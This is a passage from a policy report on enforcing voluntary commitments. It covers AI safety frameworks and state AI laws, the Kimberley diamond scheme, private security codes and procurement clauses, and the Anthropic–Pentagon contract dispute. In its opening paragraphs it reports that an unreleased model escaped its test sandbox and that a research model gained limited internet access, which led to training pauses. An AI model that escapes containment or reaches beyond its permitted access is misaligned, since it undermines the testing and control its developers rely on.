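In August 2026, OpenAI faced a situation close to the one commitment IV describes. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. An unreleased model had also escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company tests models. According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), OpenAI paused frontier training work and moved resources to safety.

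OpenAI still paused, at some cost, even though its promise had been weakened. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power the company needs. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

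But OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework as its model approached the Critical threshold. It had said in 2025 that it expected to do this before any model became Critical, and it needed to because it had never specified the safeguards such a model would require. This is still awkward for anyone relying on commitment IV, because the company that decides whether a model has crossed the threshold is also writing the rules for what happens next, and nobody outside has to agree to them.

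The index raises a related problem with commitment I. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished testing its model only after the company's staff had used it widely. The Seoul text requires a risk assessment before a model is deployed, but does not specify whether use by thousands of employees counts as deployment. If a model can escape from a sandbox, the distinction between internal and public use matters less than it did in 2024.

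### Outside auditors and shared alerts

Two voluntary agreements in autumn 2026 addressed some of what Seoul had left out. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

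The Seoul commitments most obviously lacked an auditor, and a fixed date makes a missed promise easy to spot. Five of the six companies had also signed at Seoul, including all four whose promises to pause the index criticised. However, the companies will hire their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in private security certification. The timetable is also in the wrong order, with the auditors due a month before the standards. Until the standards exist, auditors may have little to check a company against except its own framework. An auditor can find that a company has fully followed its policy even if the policy no longer requires it to stop.

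The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, among them France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to arrange outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents.

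Governments have signed the new Call themselves, rather than only hosting as before. Its alerts could also be useful, because if one developer's model breaks out of its test environment, the others have good reason to want to know within days. At Seoul, companies agreed only "to work toward information sharing". But the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so it will be hard to tell when a signatory has fallen short. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the warning system will miss many of the incidents that signatories most need to hear about.

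Neither agreement deals with the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for retreating. A company that fears losing ground to a careless rival needs to know that the rival will stop too. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would support a slowdown if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms all could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies have not defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

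## Putting national law behind the commitment

A company can leave a voluntary scheme, as X left GIFCT, or rewrite its own promise, as Anthropic did, but it cannot opt out of a statute in a country where it does business. Some governments have therefore written an international instrument's rules into their own law. Others order companies to sign the instrument, or fine them for breaking their own published promises.

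### Enacting the rule

The Kimberley Process relies on each participant to ban uncertified rough diamonds. The U.S. *Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003) became law on 25 April 2003, almost four months after the scheme took effect. Under *19 U.S.C. § 3907* (2019), anyone who breaks the rules on importing or exporting rough diamonds risks a civil penalty of up to $10,000. Deliberate offenders, including company directors who wilfully take part, risk a fine of up to $50,000 and ten years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* also applies the ordinary customs laws on seizure and forfeiture to illegally imported stones.

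Confiscating the diamonds deters a smuggler far more than the fine does. Suppose he pays $480,000 for uncertified diamonds that would sell for $600,000, a gain of $120,000. A $50,000 fine alone would not deter him even if customs officers were certain to catch him. If they also seize the diamonds, getting caught leaves him $650,000 worse off than getting away with it, and smuggling becomes unprofitable on average once his chance of getting caught exceeds about 18%. The prospect of prison should lower that threshold.

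The EU's 2002 regulation applies directly in every member state, but each government sets its own penalties, so the same offence can carry a heavier penalty in one member state than in another. Differences between Kimberley participants can be even wider, and it is easier for the Process to check whether a country has a law than whether anyone enforces it. Lebanon, for example, lost its place because a law had not been signed, while Zimbabwe remained a participant despite the smuggling.

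A national law that enacts an international rule also copies its gaps. Congress found in 2003 that "rebels and state actors" were using diamond money to finance military activities. But the American import ban follows the Kimberley certificate, so it doesn't cover violence by governments. Kimberley participants still cannot agree to include such violence in their definition of conflict diamonds.

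### Requiring a signature

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013), in force since September 2015, requires companies to sign the private security Code, rather than turning the Code itself into a statute. Officials must prohibit all or part of a company's work abroad if the company does not comply with the Code. A promise that was binding in contract is now binding in law, at least for companies the act covers. However, a company can meet the signing requirement without passing an outside audit.

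A company must declare each planned activity, with details of the client, the place, the staff and their training, and then wait. Officials have 14 days to decide whether to open a review, which should normally take no more than 30 days. Failing to declare an activity or ignoring a prohibition can bring up to a year in prison. Taking a direct part in a war, or providing services that the client can be expected to use in serious human rights violations, can bring up to three years. The authorities can also dissolve a company that defies a prohibition.

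Swissinfo's *First overseas ban for Swiss-based private security firm* reported a ban about a year after the act took effect. The firm had planned to train foreign soldiers and provide logistical support to military forces. The foreign ministry withheld the firm's name and the reasons for the ban.

Swiss officials issued no prohibitions in 2023, according to save.ch's *Private security services abroad*, or in 2024, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Private security services provided abroad in 2024* (2025). The FDFA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also records none for 2025, when 21 companies declared 82 activities. Officials opened 26 reviews in 2019, three in 2020 and one in each of the last three years.

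Companies declared 450 activities in 2017, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss private security industry is booming abroad* (2018). Part of the fall since then comes from narrower definitions. Since 2021 the government has exempted some military support work, and in 2025 it clarified that research using public sources does not count as intelligence work. The 2021 change cannot explain the sharp fall in reviews in 2020. Companies may have learned which jobs officials would refuse, or officials may have become less demanding. The figures fit either explanation.

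The act also applies mostly to work other than guarding. Only eight of the 82 activities in 2025 concerned bodyguarding, and none concerned guarding property. Many of the companies maintain weapons systems or run private investigations, which the Code was not primarily written to cover.

Prosecutors have enforced the duty to declare. After a complaint in 2023, the Attorney General's office punished one person for breaching it and dropped proceedings against two others. The ministry filed two more criminal complaints in 2025, one of which also alleges possible direct participation in hostilities. Both resulted from the ministry's own inspections, so Swiss officials do not rely entirely on what companies declare.

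A company can try to avoid the law by leaving Switzerland. It would have to move its management and ownership as well as its operations, because the act also covers companies that control a foreign security subsidiary from Switzerland. The move may not cost much, since a security company has few fixed assets. Even the act's ban on fighting abroad covers Swiss residents only if they work for a company subject to the act. The fall in declarations does not show that companies have moved, though a company that left would disappear from the statistics just like one whose work no longer needed declaring.

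### Enforcing a company's own promise

At Seoul, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, but no one could punish a company for ignoring its own. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, changed this for large developers. They must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards and outside testing. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 reuse much of California's text. All three laws define a large developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

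| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
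| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

The New York wording comes from the State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The information on Illinois's fines comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only California's law was in force by early December 2026, so the New York and Illinois laws have no enforcement record yet.

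California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* fines a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The fine also covers missing documents, unreported incidents and false statements. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clauses in California and New York mention only large developers.

Legislators reduced the fines before the laws took their final form. California cut its fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis for the state legislature. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. All three states leave civil penalties to their attorneys general, so members of the public cannot sue for them, though California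 lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The laws require more on internal use than the Seoul text did. A company must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. These rules would at least have forced OpenAI to describe its procedure before thousands of staff used a model that outsiders were still testing.

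The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is new. The auditor must see the unredacted documents, report whether the company has substantially complied, and explain any material deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. These protections are sensible, but the company still chooses its auditor and can switch to another the next year.

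A developer could not escape these laws by moving its headquarters, because they apply based on where it does business. New York's covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Capitol News Illinois reports, so a developer that withdrew from them would lose many customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models across the country. A company that operates in all three states has good reason to adopt the 72-hour deadline everywhere.

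### A strict clause and a vague one

None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk for developers. Suppose Ostrel, a fictional AI developer, is choosing between two clauses for its framework.

- **Strict:** "Outside testers will measure how much each model helps biology graduates make a listed pathogen. We will not release a model that, with safeguards on, raises their success rate by more than ten percentage points."
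- **Vague:** "We will assess biological risks as appropriate and may delay a release if we consider the remaining risk severe."

Ostrel's next model, with its safeguards on, raises the graduates' success rate from 5% to 20%. A two-month delay to improve the safeguards would cost $40 million, so Ostrel releases the model anyway.

If Ostrel chose the strict clause, an attorney general needs only the test report and the release date to prove a violation. By 2028, when Illinois's framework duty begins, Ostrel could owe up to $1 million in each of the three states for a first violation. If it chose the vague clause, it assessed the risk, and "may delay" did not require it to act, so the attorney general would probably lose even with an internal email calling the risk severe.

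The $3 million fine is too small to stop the release, but it gives Ostrel's lawyers a reason to prefer the vague clause, which allows everything the strict one allows and more. Higher fines would not solve this. A $50 million fine would probably make a company bound by the strict clause wait, but it would also give a company still drafting its framework a stronger reason to avoid that clause.

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied used vague phrases in their frameworks, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for important steps like pausing development. Many also promised to develop safeguards later instead of naming them. The researchers add that it remains legally unclear what would violate a framework under California's law. But the vague wording is weak evidence that fines make companies promise less, because the companies published these frameworks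 before the law took effect. In 2026, with the law in force, Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but the risk of a fine was not among the three reasons it gave.

The statutes do limit vagueness somewhat. Ostrel would have to publish a summary of its test results when it released the model, so customers could learn about the 15-point rise even if no court could act on it. The law would also bar it from making materially misleading statements about the risk. If it replaced the strict clause with the vague one, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. New York's requirement for detail might also rule out the vaguest clauses, depending on how the state's regulator interprets that requirement.

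### Setting a minimum

A government can avoid rewarding weak promises by deciding what every promise must contain. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. A vague framework could fail those criteria, and a company that refuses to sign must still meet the act's duties. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU approach depends on officials who can recognise a bad framework and are willing to reject it.

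EU legislators replaced the Christchurch Call's promise on terrorist content, which had no deadline or definition, with binding orders. Under a regulation that has applied since June 2022, a national authority can order a platform to remove a particular item, and the platform has one hour to delete it or block it throughout the EU. The regulation defines terrorist content and exempts journalism, research and art. A platform that persistently fails to obey orders can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

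The hour starts only when the platform receives the order. In the Christchurch case, police took nearly an hour to alert Facebook, so under this rule the video could have stayed up for almost two hours without Facebook breaking it. Each order also has to identify where the item is, which is impractical for 1.5 million copies. Platforms would still need to share hashes voluntarily to stop most copies. But the regulation would have given officials a clear case against a platform that left a reported video online for weeks.

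### Certifying countries instead of companies

A developer can escape national laws by moving to a country that has none and giving up its customers in stricter ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to make that move less attractive. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, and each country's regulator would supervise the companies there. To be certified, a country would have to put common standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. One possible standard is a licence for every model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Large data centres would also need licences, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

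Certified countries would refuse products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. Suppose Norvia, the invented diamond exporter from earlier, loses its certificate because it lets AI developers skip safety tests. Sorland might want to keep trading with Norvia and leave the punishment to others, as often happens with sanctions. But Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade ban a condition of certification, so Sorland would risk its own certificate if it kept trading. Governments would then have to organise to avoid punishing Norvia.

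Under this plan, foreign inspectors would not need to enter the leading laboratories, where they might learn technical secrets. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests that it could begin with a few major states.

The Kimberley Process also bans diamond trade with countries outside it, which gives a country with few other buyers good reason to fix its laws. This pressure has worked on some governments, such as the Republic of Congo's, which had to meet conditions before it could return.

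But Kimberley participants, which must also enforce the ban to stay in the scheme, protected Zimbabwe by never suspending it. The automatic punishment in Trager's plan has the same weakness, since it starts only after somebody withdraws a certificate. Trager and colleagues note that consensus tends to give powerful states more influence, and they list weighted voting and reserved seats as alternatives. The diamond cases suggest a stricter rule under which a country has no vote on its own certificate.

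Large countries are harder to exclude under any voting rule. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakens the trade bans or ends the agreement. The Kimberley Process has avoided that outcome partly by continuing to certify Russian stones. If an AI organisation found the United States or China in breach, it would likewise have to choose between excluding a major member and keeping it in, with much of the industry's output at stake.

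The trade ban might also need a waiver from world trade rules, like the one for diamonds. Governments might find it much harder to agree on a waiver for AI, which goes into far more products than diamonds do.

Violations are also hard to detect. Smugglers took diamonds from the Central African Republic to Cameroon even though every stone had to cross a border physically. With AI, customs officers have less to find. If a Norvian engineer uses an uncertified model to design a water pump, the finished pump may show no sign of it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve.

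Chips make the supply of AI easier to restrict than the supply of diamonds. Anyone with a shovel can dig for diamonds in the right riverbed, but training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a highly concentrated supply chain. A ban on chip exports would need the cooperation of only a few supplier countries, whereas an import ban would need customs officers in every large market to recognise products made with AI. But the chip ban would do little about models a country already has, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one.

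## Making the commitment a condition of government contracts

A government can put pressure on companies without passing a law by setting conditions on the contracts it awards. If an embassy hires guards only from ICoCA members, a company that wants the work has to join. Such a condition applies to any company that wants to sell to that buyer, whereas Switzerland's statute applies to companies based there, whoever their client is.

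### The State Department's clause

The US State Department hires armed bodyguards, building guards and emergency response teams through its Worldwide Protective Services programme. Blackwater worked under the programme's predecessor. According to a case study on ICoCA's website, the department said in 2013 that it would require bidders in the next round to be ICoCA members, provided the Code made progress and attracted much of the industry. The proviso was sensible, because a buyer that requires bidders to belong to an association with few members will get few bids.

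For the third round, the U.S. Department of State's *Worldwide Protective Services III (WPS III)* (2020) requires each bidder to provide a letter from ICoCA showing that it is "a member or transitional member in good standing", and to confirm in writing that it complies with the PSC.1 standard. If several companies bid as a team, the letter must cover all of them. Subcontractors that provide security services must also be members in good standing, which addresses the weakness that ICoCA's secretariat saw in certified companies.

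The clause excludes affiliates, which made up 40% of ICoCA's companies in October 2025. But it accepts transitional members and requires a written statement about PSC.1 rather than a certificate, so a company could meet these conditions before any auditor had examined it.

The department expected to spend as much as $15 billion over up to ten years. GardaWorld's share is capped at $1.72 billion, according to HigherGov's federal contract database entry, *Indefinite Delivery Contract 19AQMM21D0008*. By May 2026 the department had used 26% of that amount, which averages more than $80 million a year. That yearly average is dozens of times ICoCA's whole budget.

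Contracts of this size make expulsion from ICoCA much more expensive. Suppose Tarn expects $10 million in profit from an embassy contract that requires membership, and could gain $2 million by sending unvetted guards. If Tarn would lose the contract when discovered, cheating is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. The membership requirement doesn't raise that chance, and ICoCA hears of few incidents. The State Department is better placed to notice, because its own security agents supervise the contractors. Before deploying, guards must also complete 164 hours of department-approved training.

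### Has anyone lost a contract?

The ICoCA case study names four companies that worked under the 2010–17 contracts but did not win new ones: Torres International, International Development Solutions, Global Integrated Security and DynCorp International. It says this was because they did not belong to ICoCA. That explanation is doubtful, because companies compete for these contracts and can lose on price or quality. The case study also says that some companies that won later contracts were not members at the time. Two of them, Acuity and Sallyport, became certified members only in 2022. The department may have waived its condition, or the case study may have overlooked transitional membership, which the 2020 notice allowed.

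There is no confirmed case of a company losing work under this clause. The case study gives no example of the department rejecting a bid because the ICoCA letter was missing, or ending a contract because a company had lost its membership. The department did cut five years off the ordering period of a contract worth up to $290 million with another company, SOC, according to HigherGov. But SOC was a long-standing ICoCA member, so a lack of membership is unlikely to be the reason.

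The clause may still have worked. According to the case study, companies probably joined to meet their contractual obligations, which is plausible because ICoCA's fees are small compared with the value of these contracts. If every serious bidder joins in advance, the department has no serious bidders to reject for not being members.

It is less clear what happens if a company loses its membership partway through a ten-year contract. Under the 2020 notice, companies submit the letter when they bid. GardaWorld Federal Services publishes a list of the clauses it passes on to its vendors under the contract. They cover private security work abroad, inspection, stop-work orders and termination for default, but not ICoCA membership. These are mostly standard federal clauses for vendors of every kind, so the membership rule may appear elsewhere in the contract. The listed clauses would at least let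 a buyer act on a serious breach.

### Other buyers

The Defense Department told ICoCA's members in 2014 that it would treat membership as an indicator of compliance with the Code when choosing contractors. A company outside ICoCA can still win a contract, but the department's contract rules require companies that perform security work abroad to follow PSC.1 or ISO 18788.

The United Nations' 2012 guidelines on armed security companies allow it to hire one only as a last resort, and only if the company has signed the Code. The guidelines predate ICoCA, so at first this meant signing a pledge that nobody checked. A buyer that writes "signatory" into its rules needs to update them once the scheme offers something stronger.

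Private clients can set the same condition. In its member directory, ICoCA (2025) urges clients to press their security providers to join. Unlike most governments, a mining company controls the site and can let inspectors in, as Barrick did at North Mara. But harsh treatment of intruders may help protect the mine's gold, so its managers have less reason to look for abuses than a client with no such interest.

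### A procedure for the purchasing officer

Suppose an embassy needs 60 guards for three years and Tarn is one of the bidders. The official in charge could proceed as follows.

| Stage | What to require | What to accept as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting bids | Certified membership for the bidder and for every subcontractor that supplies guards | Confirmation directly from ICoCA |
| Choosing a winner | A certificate that covers this country and this kind of work | The scope printed on the certificate, and the latest audit report |
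| During the contract | Prompt reports of shootings, injuries, complaints and any change in ICoCA status | Incident logs, unannounced visits, and interviews with guards and neighbours |
| After a breach | Removal of the guards involved and a corrective plan with a deadline | A further visit to see whether the company has carried out the plan |
| Ending the contract | Handover to another company | Expulsion from ICoCA, a concealed shooting or a missed deadline |

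The officer must check the scope because a certificate may cover only a few countries, as Triple Canopy's does. The contract should also require membership for as long as the work lasts. A suitable clause might be: "The contractor and all subcontractors supplying guards will remain certified ICoCA members and report any suspension within five days."

Requiring certification from every bidder could shut out local companies that cannot yet afford it. The contracting officer could accept transitional members if they agree to pass the audit within a year, and visit them more often in the meantime.

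Ending the contract is the hardest step, because an embassy can't go without guards while officials run a new competition. Tarn knows this and may doubt that the embassy will carry out the threat to end it. The State Department's programme reduces the problem by giving contracts to several companies, all of which must bid for each job. If one fails, another has already met the entry conditions.

In an emergency, even a careful contracting officer may have to hire a company that has not made the commitment. A waiver could allow this, but expire after 90 days and name the official who approved it. If the waiver had no end date, the company would have little reason to make the commitment once it had the contract.

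### The guards at Gaza's aid sites

Bidders for State Department contracts must be American companies with experience in dangerous places and must be able to get top-secret clearance. GardaWorld's contract attracted six bids. The clause therefore puts direct pressure on only a small part of the industry, and a company that works for other clients can ignore it.

The condition can also miss American guards on a project that the US government helps to fund. In 2025 the US company UG Solutions guarded four aid distribution sites in Gaza, The Intercept (2025) reported. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation ran the sites under a scheme that Israel had approved. UG Solutions worked under a contract from another company, Safe Reach Solutions, according to NDTV's *Inside An American Mercenary Group Accused Of War Crimes In Gaza*. In June the US government announced $30 million for the foundation, according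 to ICVA (2025), a network of aid organisations that criticised the scheme.

It is unclear whether UG Solutions or Safe Reach Solutions belonged to ICoCA. The State Department's clause did not require them to, because it covers only companies working under a protective services contract. That includes subcontractors, but the clause does not apply to funding for a foundation that hires guards through intermediaries.

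Middle East Eye reported that around 2,000 people seeking aid were shot or crushed to death at the foundation's sites. That total does not show how many deaths, if any, UG Solutions' guards caused. Israel's military acknowledged that some Palestinians had been wounded at aid centres and said it had changed its procedures. UG Solutions told NDTV that its staff at the sites mainly used bullhorns, sound grenades and pepper spray.

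Outsiders had little chance to check the company's rules. Its guards were to carry M4 rifles on an earlier job at a checkpoint in Gaza. Before that job began, a spokesperson told Reuters reporters Landay and Roston that the rules on opening fire were final, but he would not disclose them or discuss how the company had won the contract. ICoCA membership would have given Palestinians somewhere to complain about the guards and given ICoCA a right to ask about those rules, but it would have had no effect on Israeli soldiers.

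The US government could close this gap by attaching the condition to all its funding, not only its contracts. Anyone who receives US funds and hires armed guards, directly or through another company, would then have to use ICoCA members. This would work only where US money pays for a large part of the project, since a recipient with other donors could turn the grant down. The rule could still matter in Gaza, because UG Solutions said when the foundation closed that it would keep providing security for aid and rebuilding there.

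### When the buyer wants fewer limits

A buyer can also use its purchasing power to make a supplier drop a restriction. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

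Both limits were contract terms, not part of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, so it relied on the buyer to honor them.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called these concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He has a serious principle on his side, which is that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight a war. But a company can refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The department could buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

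On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage, or to use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He also expected it to keep supplying the department for up to six months, a sign that even a hostile buyer could not replace its supplier immediately.

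Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million, but the ban on contractors threatened much more. Anthropic gave the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Two courts reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied it a prior hearing and exceeded what the law on supply chain risks allows. The judge added that the department was free to choose another AI vendor. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the department's other designation by two votes to one (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic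 a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised.

The California court had found that Anthropic could not alter a model once the military had installed it. Katsas's concern is easier to defend for future models because Anthropic would still train them, though the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use.

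The dispute was still open in November. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, and Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Winning in court would not bring back Anthropic's business with the military. MeriTalk reported that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other AI providers by June, and that its contractors had until 29 September to remove Anthropic's software.

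The department could have pressured Anthropic without any designation. In January 2026 Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so any developer that wants to keep its own limits risks losing the department as a customer. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its place. A company that keeps a limit alone can therefore lose sales to its rivals. If Congress banned a particular use, the ban would apply to every supplier, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer cover it.

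## Getting companies to join and stay

Most instruments aren't backed by a customer as large as the State Department, so their organisers have to make joining worthwhile for companies. Membership can bring contracts, a better reputation, a say in the rules and sometimes lighter regulation. But the company has to pay dues and auditors, may have to change how it works, and gives outsiders somewhere to complain about it. A company that cares only about money joins if the benefits exceed the costs and stays only as long as they do.

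### Voluntary schemes as clubs

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) applies the economic theory of clubs to voluntary environmental programmes. A golf club can keep non-members off the course, and one member's game hardly affects another's. A voluntary programme's reputation is similar, because only members can use the programme's name and one member's use hardly reduces its value to the others. But membership of a voluntary programme mainly requires companies to change their conduct rather than pay a fee, and that change benefits people outside the club.

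Regulators may also favour members without having promised to. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered no special treatment to companies in its voluntary 33/50 programme. Yet inspection rates fell by 6.6% for companies that joined and rose by 8% for those that did not, according to research by Innes and Sam that Potoski and Prakash cite.

Strict rules make a scheme's name more valuable, and so do audits, public disclosure and sanctions, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords". Both also make membership more expensive, so fewer companies join. A larger membership helps up to a point by making the name better known, but if every company belongs, customers can no longer use it to find the careful ones.

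If nobody checks, the scheme also risks *adverse selection*. A company with a poor record has a lot to gain from a respectable name and has to do almost nothing to get it. Once customers notice, membership does less for the reputation of careful companies, so they have less reason to join. Potoski and Prakash list Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, among the schemes as having no discernible effect on members' environmental performance.

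### An example with three companies

Merrin, Dovik and Sallow are invented security companies. They can sign a pledge that costs $10,000 a year and involves no checks, or join an association whose auditors catch every breach. The table compares the extra profit each would make with what it would spend on fees, audits and better conduct.

| Company | Pledge: yearly benefit and cost | Signs? | Association: yearly benefit and cost | Joins? |
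|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrin, already careful | $5,000; $10,000 | No | $300,000; $80,000 | Yes |
| Dovik, average | $30,000; $10,000 | Yes | $200,000; $150,000 | Yes |
| Sallow, careless | $40,000; $10,000 | Yes | $200,000; $400,000 | No |

Merrin does not sign an unchecked pledge because its clients ignore such pledges. Sallow signs one to deflect criticism. The association also attracts two of the three companies, but they are Dovik and Merrin rather than Dovik and Sallow. Only Dovik changes its conduct, because Merrin was already careful and Sallow stays outside the association and carries on as before.

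If stricter audits added $60,000 to every member's costs, Dovik would leave too. The association would have one excellent member and improve nobody's conduct. But if Sallow's clients started to insist on membership, making it worth $450,000 a year, Sallow would join and reform. Careless companies have the most room to improve. Potoski and Prakash cite an Indian rating programme that reduced pollution from the country's largest and dirtiest paper mills but not from its cleanest.

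### From 708 signatories to 101 members

By September 2013, 708 companies had signed the private security Code, according to *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues, 2013). ICoCA began work that month, and its members had to pay dues and work towards certification. ICoCA (2017) reported that four years later it had 101 member companies, only nine of them certified.

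The 600 companies may not have rejected oversight. Some may have been taken over, merged or become insolvent, all of which are frequent in the industry, according to *Certifying Private Security Companies* (MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, 2019). Others may have signed because it was easy, and then found that no client asked for more.

Cost probably mattered most to small companies. Between September 2016 and October 2017, 23 companies joined ICoCA and 23 left, 14 of them in the lowest revenue band. ICoCA did not give their reasons. But according to its board minutes of May 2025, fewer small companies with falling revenues have quit since it introduced a membership category for very small companies at the end of 2023. The minutes also record that security companies had lost contracts with humanitarian agencies because of cuts in aid budgets. A company that loses such a client has less money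 for dues and less reason to pay them.

Some departures are involuntary. ICoCA's *Membership Update Q3 2025* (2025) records two terminations between July and September 2025, but the annual report lists none for the year to October. ICoCA may have counted terminations differently in the two documents.

Certification was a bigger obstacle than dues. Under the original rules, companies without a certificate would have lost their membership rights after September 2018. Enforcing that rule could have left the association with few members. The members instead created the transitional tier, where a company could stay for up to two years from April 2018 or from the date it joined, whichever was later (ICoCA, *Transitional Membership Process*, 2020).

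ICoCA gave members three years from joining to obtain certification (ICoCA, 2020). When the pandemic delayed audits in 2020, the board offered extensions of up to six months. Companies that still missed the deadline could become affiliates if they showed they remained committed to the Code, but the board would terminate the membership of any that had not submitted a self-assessment, according to its minutes (ICoCA, 2021). This flexibility kept companies in the association, and by October 2025 ICoCA had 85 certified members. But members could also see that the board would move the deadline if enough of them were going to miss it.

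### Why Iraqi companies joined

By March 2024, 24 companies headquartered in Iraq had joined ICoCA, out of about 80 security companies thought to hold licences there. ICoCA's *Security Dynamics in Southern Iraq* attributes the demand for membership to foreign oil companies. TotalEnergies took the lead, and others, including PetroChina, Sinopec and Petronas, now require membership or certification in their tenders. ICoCA has an interest in telling clients that others already insist on membership, but it names the companies, so bidders can check the claim.

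This kind of demand can be self-reinforcing, because clients can easily require membership once many companies belong. ICoCA (2022) describes this happening in Iraq, where more clients made membership mandatory after a critical mass of companies had joined. At that stage a company gains little prestige by joining but loses work if it stays out. Potoski and Prakash note that customers may punish companies for not belonging without rewarding those that do.

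Uganda shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Four ICoCA companies, all international, worked there before 2023, and by 2025 there were ten. The secretariat attributes most of the increase to the East African Crude Oil Pipeline project.

Clients can still choose on price when membership is required. Some clients in southern Iraq still favour the lowest bidder, and ICoCA warns that companies undercut one another and then cut corners. A company could cover the cost of its certificate by spending less on training.

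### Why the diamond industry wanted certification

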